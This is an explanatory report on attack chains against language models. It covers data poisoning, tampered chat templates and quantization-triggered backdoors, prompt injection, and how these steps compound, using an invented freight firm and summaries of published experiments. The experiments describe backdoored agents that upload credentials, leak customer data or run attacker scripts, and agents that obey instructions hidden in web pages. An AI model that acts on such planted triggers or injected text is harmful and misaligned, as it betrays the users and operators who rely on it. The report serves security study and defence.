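# Attacks that combine poisoned training data, tampered model files and manipulated inputs

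## How a language model is built, shared and used

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes which fragments are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats. Developers derive its rules from enormous collections of text instead of writing them by hand, and the result is a set of files that other people can copy, change and run. Different organisations often supply the text, train the model, share the files and put the model to use, so an attacker can interfere at several points. An attack chain is a series of steps in which one step makes a later one possible or more likely to succeed. For instance, text planted in the training data might make the finished model more likely to follow instructions that the attacker puts on a web page a year later. Whether an attacker can do this depends first on what they can access, which depends on how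 the model is made.

### From raw text to a trained model

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine how it responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of simple connected units. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. What the model learns is spread across all of them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary software, where sensitive information has a specific location in memory. A reviewer can in principle find the malicious lines of code in a program, but a network of 30 billion weights has no such lines to find.

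Most developers disclose little about their training, but the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the pretraining data, code and intermediate versions of six models, along with a long technical account, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The order of events it describes is typical, though the details differ between developers.

The team first gathered web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. It then pretrained the models by running the prediction exercise on this corpus. The largest of the six models trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and four of the smaller ones on 22 trillion, which is more than anyone could read. About 10 trillion of the tokens were synthetic, or written by other models. The team left most of this synthetic text unchecked, without comparing mathematical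 solutions with reference answers or running the generated code. It reasoned that a wrong sum spoils one token and leaves the rest of the document useful. That may well be true of accidental errors, but it does not rule out harm from text that somebody planted on purpose.

The model then went through a shorter training stage on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including recordings of AI agents at work. After that it was fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In part of the fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example conversations. Another part used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checking program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well.

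Even a well-funded developer relies on data from outside sources. The K2-Horizon team processed 30 public datasets from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models and data, and accepted 16.6 million examples from them. Every example had to pass an automatic check of its structure and format, but the check did not cover whether the content was correct. The team also used synthetic data recorded from other models. In one snapshot of this data, 9.2% of the examples contained remarks about an instruction on wordiness that appeared nowhere in the example. The models that produced the text had picked up this habit elsewhere, without any attacker being involved. The team removed these examples to avoid teaching the new model to react to instructions its user never gave.

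Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most organisations therefore start with a model someone else has trained.

### Packaging, sharing and downloading

A model artifact is anything distributed as part of a model, including weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model), the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, the chat template, settings and loading code. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, warns that a change to any file the model needs to run may introduce a malicious action.

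The chat template, the least familiar item on that list, is a small program shipped with the model. It converts a conversation, with its separate turns and lists of tools, into the single continuous string that the model reads. An early version of the K2-Horizon template left out parts of some tool definitions. When an airline-booking tool needed a passenger's date of birth, the model sometimes sent it under the wrong field name and the tool rejected the call. In one evaluation run, repairing the template raised the score on a tool-use test from 74.65% to 76.98%. The bug was accidental, but it changed the model's behavior through a file that few users ever open.

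The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary machine can hold. Large models may therefore go through another step, quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. Quantized versions may come from the developer or a third party.

People share all these files on model hubs, which are public sites for models and datasets. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face between November 2023 and March 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) put the number of models there above 2 million and described a growing layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other people's work. One such account, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of the downloads of models created between August 2024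 and August 2025. Anyone who downloads a model from an intermediary has to trust both the intermediary and the original developer.

Many of these are open-weight models, meaning anyone may download the weights but not necessarily the training data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met an average of 5.19 requirements. Twenty-three of them disclosed how much data was used, five adequately explained how it was acquired, and none gave an adequate breakdown by subject area. Many reports gave partial information that earned no credit, so a release with a low score may still have disclosed something. Still, people who download a model usually cannot find out what it was trained on. They lack a provenance record, which is evidence of where data or a model came from and what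 was done to it.

Publishing an open-weight model is also permanent in practice. If someone finds a fault in the model, the publisher can take down the page but cannot remove the copies already on other people's machines.

### From model to agent

Deployment means making the model available to users, in the simplest case through a chat window. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before what the user types.

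In an agent, software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a database. Each time the model outputs a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it finishes the task. Some systems also look up relevant documents and add them to the text before the model answers.

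*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces many weaknesses of these systems to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. For example, text from a stranger's web page enters the same stream of tokens as the operator's instructions. How much this matters depends on what the agent has permission to do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

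After a model is deployed, operators save conversations, ratings and agent recordings, and some of this material becomes training data for the next model. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, treat this as a feedback loop through which hostile input to a deployed model can enter the next model's training data.

### Who can reach each step

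Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities an attacker might have: control over some training data, control over the model itself, control over resources the model reads while running, and the ability to query it. The table applies these to the steps above. It covers only access, not which kinds of attacker might want it.

| Step | Who controls it | What an outsider can reach | Access an attacker would need |
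|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer, dataset publishers and website owners | Public pages, code repositories, open datasets | The ability to publish or edit something the developer will collect |
| Pretraining | The developer and its computing provider | Almost nothing directly | An insider's account, or a break-in to training systems or storage |
| The developer's fine-tuning | The developer, often with outside datasets and hired raters | Public datasets, user ratings | The ability to contribute examples or ratings |
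| Packaging and quantization | The developer or a repackager | Published files, which anyone can copy and alter | For the original, the publisher's account or storage; for an altered copy, only the public files |
| Hub and download | The hub operator and each uploader | Upload pages | A hub account and a victim who chooses that upload, or control of a trusted account |
| A company's own fine-tuning | The company that will use the model | The public data and recordings it downloads | The ability to change those sources, or to influence the agent in the recordings |
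| Use as an agent | The company and its tool suppliers | The chat window, and the pages, emails and documents the agent reads | An ordinary user's access, or the ability to write something the agent will read |
| Feedback into training | The company, and sometimes the developer | Conversations and ratings | An ordinary user's access |

Pretraining is the hardest stage to enter directly, but its data comes largely from places where anyone can write. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that different teams typically handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that the model sits in separate storage between these steps, where loose permissions could let an insider alter the weights.

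Access does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. For example, someone who edits a public page cannot be sure that a developer will collect it, that filters will let it through, or that the model will learn the intended behaviour.

### Three kinds of attack

The simplest way to tell the attacks apart is to look at what the attacker changes.

In data poisoning, the attacker adds chosen examples to the training data so that the victim's own training run produces a model that behaves as the attacker wants. In file tampering, the attacker changes the distributed weights, template or loading code after training. In an attack at the time of use, the attacker changes only the input and leaves the model and its files unchanged.

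Some attacks fit more than one category. An attacker might download a clean model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and upload the result. Vassilev and colleagues call supplying such a model "model poisoning", but from the downloader's side it counts as tampering, because the victim received an altered file. A web page can also be poisoned data if a developer collects it for training, and a manipulated input if an agent reads it later. This is why Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the word "poisoning" insufficient unless the writer states what the attacker poisoned.

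Data poisoning and file tampering can both leave a backdoor in a model, a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition is met. For example, a coding model might write sound programs for everyone except the customers of one bank, for whom it adds a security flaw. The trigger is the word, phrase or situation in the input that activates the backdoor, in this case the mention of that bank. Attackers want a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that ordinary users don't set it off by accident.

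Prompt injection hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. It does not require a backdoor. For example, a hotel could add invisible text to its web page telling AI assistants to rank that hotel first, and a travel assistant built on a language model might do so. People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. Ranking the hotel first breaks no safety rule, but the model is following the hotel's instructions instead of its user's.

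### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers put the trigger into 200 requests and the model misbehaves in 150 of them, the rate is 75%. For a backdoor, testers also need to measure how often the same misbehaviour occurs without the trigger. If an experiment begins with an already poisoned model, the rate does not account for the attacker's chance of getting the poison into the data at all.

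Measuring a detector also requires two figures. The true positive rate is the share of malicious items the detector flags. A scanner that catches 45 of 50 tampered models has a true positive rate of 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. If the same scanner flags 19 of 950 clean models, its false positive rate is 2%.

Suppose a hub hosts 2 million models, of which 200 are malicious. At those rates, the scanner would catch 180 of the malicious models and raise false alarms on almost 40,000 others, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real. A false positive rate that is tolerable for a company checking one download can therefore be unworkable for a hub checking every model.

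### An invented company

Quillbrook Freight, an invented company with 140 employees, arranges lorry transport for small manufacturers. It wants an agent that can find a carrier, compare prices and make the booking.

Its engineers choose an open-weight model with about 30 billion weights. They download it from a model hub, using a repackager's version with a more convenient chat template instead of the original developer's version. They then fine-tune it on a public collection of 40,000 customer-service conversations and on 8,000 recordings of another firm's agent searching live websites, filling in forms and booking deliveries. That firm published the recordings for anyone to use. Finally, the engineers quantize the model to fit on the company's one suitable server.

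*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides this sort of work into the periods before, during and after fine-tuning. Quillbrook depends on strangers in at least the first two, because the model may have had hidden problems before Quillbrook received it, and outsiders wrote all of the fine-tuning examples.

The finished agent reads carriers' web pages and incoming email. It can look up customers' orders, book a lorry and pay a deposit of up to £2,000 without human approval. Quillbrook records every job and plans to fine-tune a new version on the recordings in three months.

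The company controls its own training run, the system prompt and the agent's permissions. It does not know what the original developer trained on, what the repackager changed besides the template, or which websites the other firm's agent visited. Before training, two engineers read 300 of the 8,000 recordings, and a script confirmed that the rest were in the right format.

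## How one stage of an attack strengthens the next

Someone who wants to steal the deposits that Quillbrook's agent pays could put an instruction on a carrier's web page and hope the agent obeys it. They could also start months earlier by getting bad examples into the recordings Quillbrook trains on, so that the agent is more likely to obey the instruction when it reaches the page. The early work adds expense and risk, so it makes sense only if it improves the odds of the later step enough to justify them. An early step could do this by planting a behaviour that a later input switches on, weakening a defence that a later input must get past, carrying a payload that a later change to the model activates, or turning a manipulated output into new training data.

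### How the steps connect

The simplest example is a backdoor and its trigger. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model react to a certain phrase, then later puts that phrase on a page the agent reads. The attacker gains nothing from either step alone. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) tested this combination against defences that train a model to prioritise its user's instructions over text from other sources. These defences had worked against ordinary prompt injection but failed against the combined attack, at least on the models of about 8 billion weights used in the experiments.

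An attacker can also make prompt injection easier without planting a secret trigger phrase. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) poisoned alignment data, the fine-tuning examples meant to make a model helpful and safe. Each poisoned example joined two unrelated requests and trained the model to answer the second. A model trained on enough of these examples more readily abandons its original task when new instructions appear partway through a text. This helps anyone who attempts a prompt injection, including people who had no part in the poisoning. Because there is no fixed trigger, defenders can't detect the poisoning by searching for one.

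Quantization can activate a payload because it rounds a model's weights. If a scheme rounds to the nearest tenth, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models become the same quantized model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, exploited this with a method from earlier research. They trained translation models to misbehave and calculated how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value. Then they trained the models to behave well again while keeping every weight within those limits. At full precision, the models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian and never confused friend and enemy in the tests. After quantization, the rate of such swaps reached 85.02% in the worst case. The messages were synthetic, and their regular wording may have made the swap easier to learn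 than with real traffic.

Other routine changes can also activate a dormant payload. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tested pruning, which deletes a network's smallest weights, and found that pruning 10% of the weights was enough to activate the backdoor reliably on most of the network designs tested. The attack in *Watch your steps* (2025) is activated by the user's own fine-tuning. Its designers simulated that fine-tuning while building the model, so that the bad behaviour would emerge when a user later trained it on harmless data. One planted behaviour was a weakness to jailbreaks, so the dormant payload also weakens a defence. In each case the victim completes the attack, possibly after checking the downloaded file and finding nothing wrong. Quillbrook could do this because it both fine-tunes and quantizes.

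Lastly, a model's output can carry an attack back into training. Developers often run a strong "teacher" agent on websites and train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, placed a trigger and a prompt injection in the material a teacher reads. The teacher followed the injected instructions, its recordings entered the training set, and the student learned to do the same thing when the trigger appeared again. An ordinary prompt injection affects the agent that reads it, but this one also affected a model trained later, and the attacker never needed access to the dataset. Quillbrook is exposed to this attack through the recordings it downloaded, and would be exposed in a similar way if it retrained on its own job records.

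### The chance that a whole chain works

A chain succeeds only if every step does, and the chance of each step depends on the ones before it. For four steps, A to D:

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The table applies this to an attack on Quillbrook through the other firm's recordings. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps worked | Chance of getting this far |
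|---|---|---|
| The other firm's agent visits an altered page and records itself obeying it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quillbrook trains on those recordings | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| The model learns the behaviour and keeps it through quantization | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| The finished agent meets the trigger and pays the attacker a deposit | 0.5 | 0.06 |

No single step has worse odds than 0.4, yet the whole chain has a 6% chance.

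The gain from an earlier step is P(later success given the earlier step) minus P(later success without it). Suppose the attacker's web page has a 0.1 probability (another invented figure) of getting a clean agent to pay a deposit. The backdoor raises this to 0.5, a gain of 0.4, but the attacker has only a 12% chance of getting the backdoor into place. If they post the page either way, they succeed with probability 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.148, compared with 0.1 for the page alone. The three preparatory steps therefore raise the campaign's chance of success by less than five percentage points.

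Experiments usually report the larger kind of figure, which assumes that the early step succeeded. Shao and colleagues compared a model trained on poisoned alignment data with the same model trained on clean data, and found that poisoning 10% of one dataset raised the success of prompt injection on Llama-3-8b-Instruct by 0.33 on average. This is the right comparison for measuring the gain because only the early step differs, but it doesn't account for the chance that the poison never reaches the training set. The gain also depends on how often ordinary prompt injection already works. If it succeeds nine times in ten, preparation can add at most 0.1. Preparation can therefore help an attacker more as defences against ordinary injection improve.

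A second route improves the attacker's odds without making any step easier. Suppose the attacker also uploads an altered copy of the model that Quillbrook wants, and has a 0.1 chance of getting a working backdoor into the company this way. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.88 × 0.90) = 0.208. Multiplying by 0.5 for the final step gives about 0.10, up from 0.06. A defender who completely blocks the route through the recordings would still face a 5% chance of losing a deposit to the backdoor in the altered copy.

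If 50 companies each faced the same 6% risk as Quillbrook, an attacker who didn't care which of them paid could expect 50 × 0.06 = 3 successes from one set of altered pages. These successes would all depend on the same first step, so half the time there would be no victims, and the other half there would be six on average.

### What extra steps cost the attacker

Each step of an attack gives someone a chance to detect it. If each of four steps has an independent 20% chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, compared with 20% for an attacker whose only step is posting a web page.

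However, detections are often not independent. Suppose the same trigger phrase appears in the altered pages, the recordings, the model's behaviour and the page that sets it off. If the phrase looks innocent to one reviewer, it will probably look innocent to the others. In the extreme case, where either all four checks catch it or all four miss it, the overall chance of detection falls from 59% back to 20%. But a shared trigger also makes defenders more likely to uncover the whole attack, since an engineer who finds the phrase in one place can search for it everywhere else. The chance of finding all four steps could rise from 0.16% with independent checks to as high as 20%.

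The estimate can also be too low. If no two of the four checks ever caught the same attack, each would add its full 20% and the total would be 80%. So "20% per step" is compatible with anything from 20% to 80% overall. Detection protects Quillbrook only if it comes before the deposit leaves and somebody works out what the alarm means.

The stages of an attack can also succeed or fail together. Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker who knows which actions the agent can take and in what format. A wrong guess about either would spoil both the recordings and the final payment. Multiplying average success rates from separate experiments would then underestimate the chance that the whole chain succeeds.

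A longer chain also leaves more decisions to other people. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who publishes a model on a hub and has to guess how users will quantize it, from an insider, who knows the method in advance. When the quantization method changed, how well their attack survived depended on the method and the type of model, and the number of bits alone did not predict it. The same payload's chance of success can therefore differ considerably depending on whether an outsider or an insider planted it.

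### An experiment on combining attacks

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, measured such gains directly, though for image classifiers and mostly for attacks on privacy. They paired a primary attack with a support attack and distinguished three levels at which the support attack can help. At the preparation level, it supplies something the attacker needs before starting. At the execution level, it gives the primary attack extra information while the primary attack runs. At the evaluation level, it corrects the results afterwards.

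Their most dramatic result came from using one attack to prepare for another. The primary attack tried to infer, from a classifier's internal signals, whether a picture belonged to a broader category such as animals. On one network, ResNet18, it was right half the time, no better than chance. The support attack estimated what share of the classifier's training pictures belonged to that category, and the team used the estimate to balance the primary attack's own training examples. Accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.894. Much of that gain reflects how badly the primary attack had done alone. On another network, DenseNet121, the same help raised accuracy only from 0.911 to 0.929.

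Adding more attacks to a combination did not increase success proportionally. When Liu and colleagues used a third attack to improve the support attack on ResNet18, attack accuracy rose only from 0.894 to 0.901. In one case, a combination cut an attack's accuracy from 0.890 to 0.610. The classifiers in that case were trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to hide individual examples. They had lost most of their own accuracy to the noise, so the result may not carry over to useful models.

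The study deliberately excludes attacks during training because Liu and colleagues thought it too strong to assume that one attacker could interfere with both the training and the use of a model. That view is reasonable for a classifier that a company trains privately on its own pictures, but less convincing for language models, whose developers collect data from pages and datasets that strangers can edit. Because of this exclusion, the measured gains cannot be used to estimate the gains in a chain of attacks that begins with poisoned data.

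### How attack frameworks name the steps

Security teams commonly describe a campaign as a series of stages. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists 16 "tactics", or attackers' aims, in order from reconnaissance to final impact, along with the "techniques" used to achieve them. It has entries for training data poisoning and model manipulation, and in July 2026 MITRE added one for changes to chat templates and other files that construct the model's prompt.

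The catalogue links techniques to aims, countermeasures and case studies, and the case studies give the order of events. In the case study on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter conversations, users had access to the bot, their abusive messages entered its training data, and the bot then repeated such language to other people. The entry does not estimate how much one step raised the odds of another. Some technique descriptions mention that one technique can aid another, but they give no figure either. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. The filter grades each technique separately, so a combination of two mature techniques could still be untested.

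NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. "Poison" means putting malicious material anywhere the model will process it, including in training data or on a web page. The framework therefore groups altering training data and planting instructions on a web page into one stage, although the interaction between them may decide whether an attack works. It comes closer to describing how stages interact in its "iterate/pivot" loop, where an attacker uses a hijacked agent to poison more sources. NVIDIA lists defences for every stage but does not measure how stopping one stage would affect the others' chances of success.

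*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks that begin with a prompt injection into seven stages, all of which happen while the model is in use. The abstract reports that, among 36 studies and incidents, at least 21 attacks passed through four or more stages, but the introduction gives the figure as 15. Long attacks therefore exist, but neither count measures whether the early stages made the later ones more likely. Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip or merge stages. Jailbreaking, the second stage, may be unnecessary if the injected instruction asks for something the model would do anyway, such as paying a deposit in the case of Quillbrook's agent.

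These maps can still help a defender decide where to intervene. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as a flow of ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques attackers relied on. In the Quillbrook example, the poisoned recordings and the altered model both lead to a deposit that no human approves. Requiring human approval would add a check against both, even if nobody at the company found the backdoor.

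## Poisoning the training data

Quillbrook's agent learned from text that strangers wrote, including the original developer's pretraining data, the customer-service conversations and the recordings of another firm's agent. An attacker who plants examples in any of these sources needs no access to Quillbrook's own systems.

### How a pairing becomes a behaviour

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make each correct next token more likely. Suppose a few hundred documents contain ordinary prose, then a rare phrase, then nonsense. Only the phrase predicts the nonsense, so training gradually links the two. Clean documents train the model to write sensible text, but they almost never contain the phrase, so they do little to weaken the link. Training therefore moves the weights towards a model that writes normally until the phrase appears, because such a model fits both kinds of document.

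Clean data helps to hide the backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to run commands for its user and, once the date in the system prompt reached a chosen year, to also upload the user's credentials. They varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately over 161 training runs. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of the 27 models that learned it did.

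Some triggers are easier to learn than others. In a web-browsing experiment, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training examples with a trigger about 100 tokens long. The attack succeeded 98.2% of the time when the trigger read like a normal label on a web page, but only 8.4% of the time when it was a string of random-looking codes. Poisoning 25% of the examples raised the random-looking trigger's success rate to 59%, but made the agent worse at its ordinary work. So an attacker who picks a trigger that nobody could type by accident may have to poison much more of the training data.

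### How outsiders get text into the data

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

One way to poison training data exploits image datasets that list web addresses and captions, leaving each user to download the pictures. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. A second way exploits Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its text. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before its turn. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within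 minutes, but the snapshot would keep the edit permanently.

Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. They also proposed randomising or delaying the snapshots. Six of the ten datasets they first studied adopted the hash checks, but three datasets published after the paper first appeared lacked them.

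Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern pretraining dataset. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at ordinary web pages with comment sections. To avoid harming real sites, they took archived pages, replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the extraction and filtering tools of an open model project. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages then passed the filters for length, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

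0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Most of the pages in this calculation have no comments, and an attacker can skip those. Of the comments posted, about 4% would get through. The estimate relies on one set of filters and doesn't account for spam protection on the websites' own servers. The same method ruled out automated adverts as a route into the data, because the plain text that crawlers extract doesn't include their text.

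### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could poison a model with a fixed number of documents, however large the training dataset. Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a dataset of a trillion tokens, that means a billion poisoned tokens, which makes attacks on large models seem impractical.

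The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models trained on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in random positions. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of a real one, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, a behaviour that is harmless in itself and easy to measure before any fine-tuning. The researchers measured it using perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. An increase of 50 already meant visibly broken text.

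The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. For comparison, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini's team that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would amount to 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset.

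The pattern also held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They then fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

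One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of poisoned documents also worked when the team doubled the data without enlarging the model. Dilution may do little to weaken a backdoor, since the extra clean documents don't contain the trigger.

These results do not show whether 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour, or any behaviour in a leading model. The AI developer Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, points out that earlier work found it harder to backdoor code or bypass safety rules than to produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the result as making such attacks more plausible, but not as proof that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The experiment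 also used far less training data than the biggest K2-Horizon model, which trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, 58 times as many as the experiment's largest model. Souly and colleagues did not show that their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The figure of 250 also may not apply to web comments. At the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the data, which is feasible with automation. But the comments in their study averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the other study averaged 1,680 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

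In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder behaviour, making an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to train them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. One version of the backdoor used a rare string as the trigger, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other used file paths containing a particular company's name, which could occur on that company's machines without further action by the attacker.

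When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the prompts with such a path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. The path trigger also worked for paths that did not appear in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

However, 0.1% of this dataset is about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The harder behaviour may well need more poison. But these agents also went through full clean training afterwards, which the gibberish models did not, so complexity alone may not explain the gap. The success rate for the path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. All three models trained on the same amount of text,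 so this doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for such a behaviour.

The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poison. Some of the documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others stated the rule in passing, for example in what looked like notes on a software change. With the path trigger, the attack on the largest agent succeeded 3.2% of the time using sample conversations and 92.7% of the time using plain statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns such a statement as a fact about the world, and that later training on how to hold a conversation does not correct it.

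### Poisoning an agent's examples directly

An attacker can get examples into a fine-tuning dataset by publishing recordings of agents at work or by posing as a data supplier. Boisvert and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on retail customer-service agents that call software tools. They added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean ones taken from recordings of successful runs. In the poisoned examples, the agent encountered a trigger and then sent the customer's data to an outside server.

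With 40 poisoned examples in its training data, the agent never leaked anything. The attack success rate was 1.02% with 80 examples and 97.1% with 100, which made up 2.5% of the data. The agent did its normal work about as well as one trained only on clean data, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect a problem. In the web-browsing setting, 225 examples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples in the shop setting, the success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

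Boisvert and colleagues kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied both, so their runs can separate the two effects. No model in those runs learned the credential-stealing backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half the data, and attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), however, reports success above 90% from 23 examples in a small adapter.

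| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writing gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning for tool use | Leaking customer data | 40 | 100 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, fine-tuning for browsing | Leaking the user's goal | Under 225 | 454 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning for commands | Uploading credentials | Under 750 | Usually about 1,000 |
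| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, adapter | A backdoor in the adapter | Under 15 | 23 |

The studies define success differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack varies more than fortyfold, and a defender can't treat 250 or any other number in the table as a safe limit. More usefully, the results show that adding clean data is a poor defence against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

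### Poison that looks like clean data

All the poisoned examples so far contain or describe the trigger and the bad behaviour, so somebody who read the right example could in principle notice the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which a reader would find almost no sign of the poisoning.

Draganov and colleagues adapted subliminal learning, in which, as Scientific American explains, a student model picks up unrelated traits, such as a favourite animal, from its teacher's answers. The original effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different model families. The researchers told a teacher to love a particular target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday requests as briefly as possible. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in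 which another model detected even slight fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching short answers. For example, one gives the passive form of a sentence about an engineer.

Students trained on this data took on the preference anyway. Each student answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion, and its score was how often it named the target. Data from Google's Gemma 3 changed the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and of models from several other developers. Llama 3.1 named Reagan in 74% of its answers, Qwen3 in 96% and Gemma 4 in only 6%. When trained on clean data, the same models never named the target.

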